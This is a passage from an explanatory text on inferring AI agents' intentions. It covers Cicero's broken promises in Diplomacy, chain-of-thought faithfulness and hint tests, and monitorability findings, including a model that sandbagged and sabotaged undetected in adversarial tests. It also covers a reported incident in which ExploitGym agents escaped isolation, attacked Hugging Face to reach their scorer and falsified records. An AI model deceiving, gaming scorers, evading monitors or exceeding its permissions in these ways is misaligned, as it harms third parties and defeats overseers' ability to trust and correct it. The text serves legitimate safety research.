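Here *u* is the score Cicero can expect at the end of the game if the others follow their predicted policies $\pi$, and $\tau(a)$ is the estimated probability that a human player would choose *a* after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has already told people, but its weight $\lambda$ is only 0.003. If the conversations make one set of orders 100 times less likely than another, the penalty is 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014, on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1. In that case, Cicero will break its word if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.014.

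Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders in its latest intent. On Cohen and Levesque's account, an intention includes a commitment, but Cicero can replace its intent entirely after the next message.

Unlike the Frogger generator, which had no input that could distinguish two agents with different motives, Cicero's dialogue model receives the agent's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues changed the plan while keeping the position the same. When England planned to take Belgium, the model wrote a message asking France to support the move. When England planned to help France into Belgium, the message offered France support instead. These examples are illustrative, but they are a small intervention test in which changing the plan changed the message to match.

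### Labelling messages with the orders they imply

Bakhtin and colleagues trained the dialogue model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played online. The records contain messages and final orders, but not what a player was planning when writing a particular message. The final orders would often be the wrong label for a message, because the player may have been lying or changed plans later in the turn.

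*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team got round this by training another network, the intent model, to predict a player's orders from the conversation. They removed from its training data the 5 percent of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied, judging by how probable it was that somebody would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut the conversation off right after it, added a line from each side confirming that the orders were in, and had the intent model predict the orders.

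The researchers also labelled 194 messages by hand. The intent model's predictions contained the right orders for 97 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for a basic version.

Each label is a guess about what an honest player would do if the talking stopped there. If Germany promises England to move to Sweden while secretly planning to attack Norway, the intent model should label the message with the move to Sweden. The dialogue model then learns from the lie how people announce that move and can use the same words when Cicero really plans it, so the method can get truthful announcements from partly dishonest data. But the label records only what the message implies. The sender's actual intention remains unknown, and the 97 percent measures agreement with the researchers' reading of the messages.

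### Cicero's results and the match with its plan

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against players who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. These results are evidence that Cicero played well, but they don't measure whether its messages were truthful.

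Two Diplomacy experts rated messages that three versions of the dialogue model wrote in 126 situations. Both experts had co-authored the paper, but they did not know which version had written each message.

| What the model received | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.2% | 61.9% |
| Conversation and board | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 92.9% | 87.3% |

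Even the model that was given neither the plan nor the board wrote messages consistent with the plan about three quarters of the time, probably because a friendly or vague message contradicts very few plans. Giving the model the intent reduced inconsistent messages from 21 to 9.

The team also built a filter that blocked a message if it made Cicero's planned orders look less likely. In a set of 1,013 messages from an early version, experts found 20 that contradicted those orders. The filter caught 13 of the 20, but also blocked 24 percent of the other messages. Another filter compared candidate messages by their expected effect on Cicero's score and removed the worst, such as one that would warn an opponent of an attack. Cicero could therefore mislead a player by leaving out its plans, even if everything it sent was true.

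### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but they reported that it occasionally contradicted its plans. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes a stronger claim by one of the developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. After examining transcripts of Cicero's games, Park and colleagues concluded that neither claim was true.

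A player can send an honest message and then change plans, so the final order contradicts what the message said. Suppose Cicero is playing Germany and tells England that the German fleet will move to Sweden, as its planner currently intends. Then a message from France makes an attack on Denmark look likely, and the planner sends the fleet there instead. Unless Cicero writes to England again, England will act on the old plan.

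This reply does not work for one of Park and colleagues' cases. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero arranged the attack before it promised to protect England, so it cannot have changed its mind after the promise, and they call this premeditated deception.

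The order of the messages is good evidence that the assurance was false when Cicero gave it, but weaker evidence that Cicero had worked out a scheme. An intent contains only definite orders, so it could not represent a conditional promise to defend England if somebody attacked. The orders for later turns also came from a network that imitates people, and Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship during a game. The dialogue model may have written the assurance because human players often do so in similar conversations. This would still be deception as Park and colleagues define it, since they require only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. But they also write that Cicero never intended to keep its commitment, which depends on what the planner had chosen at the time.

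A message could also be false because it was out of date. In the fast league games, a separate machine wrote to each player, and only a message from that player could interrupt it. If Cicero had just dropped a plan because of something France wrote, it might therefore still tell England about that plan.

Other false statements had nothing to do with the plan. After Cicero broke down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent contains no information about such things. The developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce invented remarks about personal life and similar subjects, but the block did not stop this one.

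Cicero's explanations of past moves had a similar weakness. Playing Austria in another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. This might have been the real cause, since the planner does predict other players' moves. But the dialogue model received past orders and planned future orders, not the predictions behind the attack, so its answer was a post hoc rationale, no more closely connected to the cause than a caption in Frogger.

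### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players departed from the moves they had announced. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were programs. A parser trained on annotated Diplomacy messages extracted the moves each sender promised. The researchers counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders.

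| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people. However, only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it missed 29 percent of the broken commitments in a test sample. The percentages being compared are also shares of all messages, including those without a promise. If one in ten of Cicero's messages to people contained a promise, it would have broken nearly 8 percent of its promises to them.

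Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the listener goes on relying on the old agreement. Their measure therefore cannot separate a false statement from a plan that changed later. It also misses promises that don't name a move, such as an agreement to form an alliance. Park and colleagues' cases are mostly promises of that kind, including the promise of protection and the non-aggression agreement. Both findings can therefore be right, since Cicero usually gave the orders it had announced for the current turn, as its designers had trained it to do, but was much less dependable about longer-term promises.

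People's impressions did not match the counts. They marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. They were poor judges of lies in any case, correctly identifying only five among the 2,276 messages people sent to one another.

### Language models without a planner

More recent studies have had general-purpose language models choose the moves as well as write the messages. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the Diplomacy board in text, so that ordinary language models can play without special training. Each model negotiates and then writes its orders, with no separate planner connecting the two. They report that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another. They also compared four of the models on how aggressively they wrote and how reliable they were as partners,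 and found that some changed their strategy dramatically against stronger opponents.

Some of the broken promises may have been accidents. The game software rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and a model could break a promise by writing an illegal order. Negotiation may also sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI's o3 clearly outplayed Kimi K2 when nobody could send messages, but its lead almost disappeared when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to attack its allies.

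In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six simpler games in which players announce an action and then privately choose one. The models chose something other than the announced action in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Many of these deviations helped the model that made them, but not all of them hurt the group. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go, so a player who announced a visit can make everyone better off by staying at home.

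However, the researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same situations. They covered every possible combination, so a model might be told that it had announced something it would never have chosen. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That does not follow, because a model's own announcement might reflect what it was already going to do. The experiment shows that models often don't act on an announcement in the prompt, but it does not measure how well their own stated intentions predict their behaviour.

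Another language model read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 of these deviations. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that the model was breaking a promise.

### Reading the reason from a goal tree

Cicero's planner outputs orders, but its reasons for choosing them are numerical estimates. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its goals, beliefs and available plans under names its programmers chose, so a program can look up why it acted. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier method for looking up these reasons.

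The method uses a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. At some branches the agent has to carry out all the options, and at others it chooses one. Conditions attached to the options determine which are available. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in three ways:

- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's.
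- Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there.
- Coffee from the shop is good, but costs money.

Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

To answer, the program starts at that action and works up through the tree, collecting the goals that the action served. It leaves out goals where the agent merely chose between options, since the chosen option is more informative. It adds the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out alternatives. If the agent did not take an available alternative, the program adds that the agent valued it less, which brings the total to six factors.

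A contrastive question names an alternative, as in "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" The program finds the lowest point in the tree from which both actions branch, here the goal of getting a staff card. Everything above that point applies equally to both cards, so the program leaves it out of the explanation.

| Factor | Full answer | Contrastive answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | yes | no |
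| A staff card was available | yes | no |
| Ann was not in her office | yes | no |
| The agent valued kitchen coffee above shop coffee | yes | no |
| The agent had its own card | yes | yes |
| The agent valued using its own card above using a colleague's | yes | yes |

In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant once the full answer had more than ten factors.

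Winikoff then tested the explanations on people and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, on a five-point scale. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who were given no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

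When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. One contrastive explanation they disliked was about why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The robot answered that it had a spatula, because the program had compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake in the air. Many readers may instead have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and the answer left out that the first side was ready.

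These questions were all about trust, preference and perceived understanding. Nobody had to predict what the robot or the drone would do next, so the study did not measure legibility.

### The price of a built-in reason

The goals and conditions in such an explanation are the ones the program used to select the action. If the agent's information is out of date and Ann is in her office, the explanation is still faithful, because the agent acted on the belief that she was out. An observer can also use the explanation to predict the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent loses its own card, it should try to borrow a colleague's.

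The statements about what the agent values are less reliable. In Winikoff's basic method, the program infers them from the agent's choice. If the agent had picked between the two cards at random, the program would still report that the agent valued its own card more. Programmers can avoid this by recording a value for each option and having the agent choose by those values, which Winikoff describes as a straightforward addition.

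The wording can also introduce errors. In the human study, software selected the factors, but a person put them into English. The full explanations for two of the drone situations mention a task to guide a first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The mistake might be in the tree or in the wording, but participants could not have known that the explanation did not match the agent.

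The main drawback is that somebody has to write the tree, and the agent has to act according to it. A tree for the hospital robot would contain a condition about shiny floors only if the designers had put one there. If a trained network did the steering at a level below the tree, the robot might avoid the polished corridor for a reason that isn't in the tree. The Frogger agent, the driving controllers and general-purpose language models have no such tree.

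For agents of this kind, Winikoff suggests building a graph of their observed behaviour and using it to ascribe beliefs and intentions to them. Other researchers have already done this for simple "why" questions. The explanation would then depend on how well the graph predicts the agent. Like the labels on Cicero's training messages, the intentions it cites would be inferred from observed behaviour.

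## Language models that reason in writing before they answer or act

Cicero's messages described orders that a planner had already chosen. A language model can instead write its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and then continue the same text with an answer or an action. Developers use reinforcement learning to train some language models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they respond.

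Each word such a model writes depends on the words before it. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the probability of a complete output is

$$p(r,a\mid q)=p(r\mid q)\;p(a\mid q,r)$$

A model that answers first and explains afterwards writes a post hoc rationale, and the probability of its output is

$$p(a,r\mid q)=p(a\mid q)\;p(r\mid q,a)$$

Both models could produce the same reasoning and the same answer, so the content of the reasoning does not show which came first. Editing the reasoning can show this, because an edit can change the answer only if the model wrote the reasoning first. Even when it did, the edit may have little effect on the answer, as the tests on driving models showed.

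A chain of thought can also affect the action and still be incomplete. Suppose a language model steers the hospital robot, and light reflected from the floor makes the model more likely to write "The right corridor is crowded, so I will turn left." The robot turns left because of this sentence, but the sentence doesn't mention the reflected light that made the model more likely to write it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

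Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the truncation test. For reasoning with steps $r_1,\ldots,r_n$, the score of step $i$ is

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\ldots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1})$$

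The score for step *i* is how far the log probability of the answer falls when researchers remove that step and everything after it. Suppose a model writes five steps and then gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If the probability was already 0.90 after the first step, the score for step 2 is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, so the last four steps made little difference. If the probability was only 0.30 after the first step, the score for step 2 is about 1.15.

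Truncating the reasoning has an advantage over inserting text into it, because an inserted sentence may change the answer just by being so unlike the model's own writing. The same doubt applies to the experiments that replaced whole rationales in driving models.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information by paraphrasing the beginning and letting the model continue from there. If it had, the paraphrase would have destroyed that information, and paraphrasing more of the text would not have made the model more likely to reach its original answer. On most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as the paraphrased part grew longer, which suggests that it was using the ordinary meaning of the text.

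The results of the other tests varied widely by task. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) summarises them as showing that larger models tend to be less faithful. A likely reason is that larger models can more often work out the answer without writing anything down.

A low score on these tests does not show that the reasoning is false. A mathematician who immediately sees that a statement is true can still write a correct proof of it, and losing the last page would not make her less confident. The tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, so they cannot detect influences on the answer that the text leaves out.

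### Asking with and without a hint

Researchers use the hint test to look for such omissions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Here are invented results for 500 questions with four options each.

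| Answer after the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 380 |
| Changed to the hinted option | 100 |
| Changed to one of the other two options | 20 |

Only the 100 questions in the second row count toward the faithfulness rate. If the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of them, the rate is 40 percent. The rate leaves out the 380 unchanged answers, even if the hint made the model more confident in some of them.

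The third row gives a rough idea of how many answers changed by chance. The hint gave the model no reason to choose either of the other two options, yet about ten answers moved to each. So perhaps ten of the 100 moves to the hinted option were also due to chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to report. The rate would then be 40 out of 90, or 44 percent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples were always in the same position. The bias changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it and often contained arguments for the wrong answer. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study chose the stockings on the right but gave reasons other than position.

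Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports less than 20 percent for the same work, perhaps because it refers to different results. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

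### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Several were their developers' flagship models in early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When given one of five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the runs, or 10,276 times. A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare.

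Young scored these cases in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as references to the professor and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models judged the cases without a match.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
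| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the main method, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, 89.9 percent. Model size explained almost none of the variation in these rates.

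The scoring method can matter as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. The two methods disagreed most on the cases involving the professor, probably because a model can mention an opinion without admitting that it had an effect. A model might write, "The professor favours B, but I will work it out myself," and then choose B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, although the model denies that the professor made a difference. Young gave the panel only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so it could miss an acknowledgement further on.

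The differences between the two studies make it hard to tell whether models have become more likely to acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8 percent of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed since the earlier study. The studies agree only that DeepSeek-R1 often fails to mention such a hint, which happened about a quarter of the time in Young's results.

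Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. Some of it may be due to brevity, since an answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less about the hint than someone who reads the reasoning.

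Models were most open about hints that involved cheating and least open about those that exerted social pressure. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and less than 2 percent of helpful ones. Somebody who reads the reasoning to catch misconduct could still miss it, however. Young also reports that the models in Chen's study mentioned exploiting hints less than 2 percent of the time after reinforcement learning had taught them to do so for reward. A model can admit to using a hint labelled as stolen by repeating the label, but a habit learned in training comes with no such wording.

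### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Researchers disagree about what such omissions imply. Fazl Barez and colleagues stated the sceptical view in the title of their 2025 preprint, *Chain-of-thought is not explainability*. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) cites the preprint together with the work of Turpin, Lanham and Chen. The hint results support at least part of the sceptical view, because they show that a reader who treats a chain of thought as the full explanation of an answer will often be wrong.

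Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, put the opposing view in the title of a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites the post.) One argument for this view is that an omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false. Suppose a doctor hears a colleague's diagnosis, looks harder for symptoms that fit it, and explains her own diagnosis by listing those symptoms. The symptoms may have persuaded her. Her account leaves out why she noticed them, but another doctor could still check it for mistakes.

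This defence is weaker for the hint tests than for the doctor. The hinted answers in Young's experiment were always meant to be wrong, so an argument for one usually contained an error. A reader could find the error without knowing about the hint. But they would not learn that the model had been likely to err towards the hinted answer, and they would need to know that to anticipate its next answer.

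Another argument is that a model depends more on written reasoning when the task is harder. A model can copy a hinted letter without writing anything down, so the hint test covers a case where it hardly needs the reasoning. A plan with many dependent steps may be too hard for the model to work out without writing, in which case parts of the plan have to appear in the text, where somebody can read them. The full title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* states the general claim, that task difficulty shapes the causal role of a chain of thought.

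Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models of the time were much less capable when they could not reason in text, and that the most sophisticated known examples of deception all relied on written reasoning. They caution that researchers might not recognise deceptive reasoning if a model didn't write it down. They also expect the advantage of reasoning in text to shrink, because models can do more and more computation before they produce a word.

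A hard task may force a model to write out its method but not its reason for choosing the goal. Similarly, a man who plans a complicated journey on paper has to write down the trains and connections, but not why he wants to go.

One solution is to make the answer depend on the text by design. In a method that Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model translates the question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the software reached the answer, much as Winikoff's goal tree is for a BDI agent. But it doesn't show why the language model translated the question that way, and Young points out that the method fails for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

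The sceptics are right that most language models' chains of thought can't be trusted to give every cause of an answer. Their opponents have a good case for the more modest claim that reading a chain of thought is often better than not reading it. Young attributes a version of this distinction to Bowen Baker and colleagues, who separate the strict requirement that a text mirror the model's computation from the practical requirement that it reveal behaviour relevant to safety.

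### Monitorability

Being able to read a model's reasoning matters most in practice for agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web or send messages. An agent may take thousands of actions in a single task, and developers use other models to read its reasoning and flag anything it does that appears to be forbidden. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect a property of the agent's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

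Legibility differs from faithfulness. An agent that writes "I will delete the failing test" is easy to monitor for tampering, even if it gives a false reason for the deletion. Another agent might describe every calculation accurately but leave out the one fact a monitor needs.

Suppose researchers collect 100 runs in which an agent broke a rule and 100 in which it did not. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 55 of the violations. When it can also read the reasoning, it catches 85, or 30 more. In both cases it wrongly flags five of the harmless runs. If the same monitor catches 55 violations by a newer model without the reasoning and 60 with it, the newer model's reasoning is much less useful to the monitor.

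OpenAI runs a standard set of monitorability evaluations on its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable released model, reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as saying that monitorability was "significantly lower" at most output lengths. Comparing by length is useful because a model that wrote less would also give a monitor less to read.

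*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's description of two kinds of tests that OpenAI ran on Astra. In non-adversarial tests, the researchers did not interfere with the signals Astra gave the monitor. In adversarial tests, they gave it an incentive to avoid detection, and it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being noticed and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That conclusion agrees with the argument from difficulty.

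The safety overview stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which makes them evidence of an ability rather than a tendency. But the system card also reports a decrease in the standard evaluations, so the change is not limited to cases where Astra is asked to hide something.

OpenAI also presents evidence that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not specify what produced the flags. If they came from a monitor that relies on the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could explain part of the drop. For example, if the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80, while the newer one misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40, flags would fall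 by half but misbehaviour by only a fifth.

OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, and says the results show the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. One possibility is to read the model's activations instead of its text.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible, but ExploitGym's developers didn't know this when they set them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents did so, and roughly 700 went on to join the attack.

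METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited chains of thought. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

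Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. To study motive, it took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons they had given, with more than one label allowed per agent.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
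| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the program that would decide whether an agent had passed. Almost every agent mentioned both the scorer and solutions, so these counts can't show which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore also classified each agent by its primary motive. It classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand or get access to the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it.

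The circumstances also gave the agents reason to investigate the scorer. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the group had worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym expected. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the evaluation made no such check, but the mistaken belief explains why agents that already had the answers kept looking for information about the scorer.

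Activity around Hugging Face fell after the agents failed to find anything useful about the scorer. The drop fits METR's conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time for reasons METR could not determine.

METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, but its investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. They describe GPT-5.6 Sol as often unreliable at this kind of analysis and inclined to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of the model had also joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

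In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of actions. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer and showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. Their reasoning was often frank. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

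Such frankness makes the agents' stated motives more credible, but the hint test is a reason for caution about unstated ones, since models often leave out things that have influenced them. An agent's statement that it wants to see the scorer's code is reasonable evidence that the scorer had something to do with its choice. METR's scans found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but an agent's failure to mention human overseers is weaker evidence that they played no part.

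The agents' stated reasons may also omit the influence of the group. Of the 533 agents active on the main message board when the attack grew, more than 90 percent soon joined it, yet only 21 of the 100 in METR's sample gave helping others as a reason. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and that they joined existing teams without much deliberation. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agents may therefore have joined partly because others had, and cited the scorer because other agents were giving that reason. Young's models were least likely to acknowledge hints that exerted social pressure, but those were different models answering exam questions, so this explanation is only a possibility.

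An intervention test could have helped to establish why the agents joined the attack. Researchers could have told one set of agents exactly how the scorer worked and checked whether they still joined. In another set of runs, they could have left the scorer unexplained and removed the other agents' messages. METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents had written and done.

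### What it takes to attribute an intention

Even a complete set of transcripts would not settle whether the agents intended anything. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. They argue that knowing any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer to infer the third. If a dog wants food and believes that a sausage is on the table, it will probably go to the table. If it wants food and goes to the table, it probably believes there is something to eat there.

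An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, but researchers do not know which drives a language model has, if any, and its beliefs are also unstable. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get the model to admit to being Gemini. They conclude that the instructions had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so it was not lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

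In other cases, a model may be playing a role. In one test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president, played by the user. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its character's posture and expression, as a novelist would. This would count as a lie under the test. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it seemed to be treating the exchange as fiction.

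A single act that looks deceptive can have a simple cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. This is an intervention test, because it changes the owner's apparent belief. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for language models, with careful changes to the situation described in the prompt.

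In ordinary conversation, a language model only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, an observer has no separate action to show which statement it believes. Agents with tools are easier to interpret because their actions can conflict with their words. The Hugging Face agents worked towards the same ends for days and showed in writing that they knew they had no permission, so role-play or a passing reflex is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole.

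It is harder to determine what any one agent wanted. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and several described this as a sacrifice. But many of them believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, in which case they had little to lose. One agent with a large part of its budget left hesitated to give it up, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. Its decision is consistent with wanting to help the others, but also with not caring about a run it expected to fail.

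The same uncertainty affects research on automatic deception detectors. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest, and chains of thought are a tempting source of labels. Smith and colleagues accept that a model gives a fairly clear example of deception when it openly writes that it intends to deceive. But labels based on such statements count all other deception as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising only deception that the model had put into words. To tell whether a detector that reads activations works, researchers would need examples of deception that the model had not written about.

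## Translating a model's activations into sentences

A language model's activations may contain information missing from its written reasoning, but each activation is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Ordinary machine translation would need activations paired with correct sentences, and no such collection exists. The Frogger translator used people's words as the correct answers, so its sentences reflected how people think about the game. Other researchers have looked for ways to check a translation against the activation itself.

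### Messages between cars that cannot see each other

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) worked with agents that had learned to send each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction without colliding. The researchers had records of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people, including more than 2,000 typed messages, but no message from either group came with a translation.

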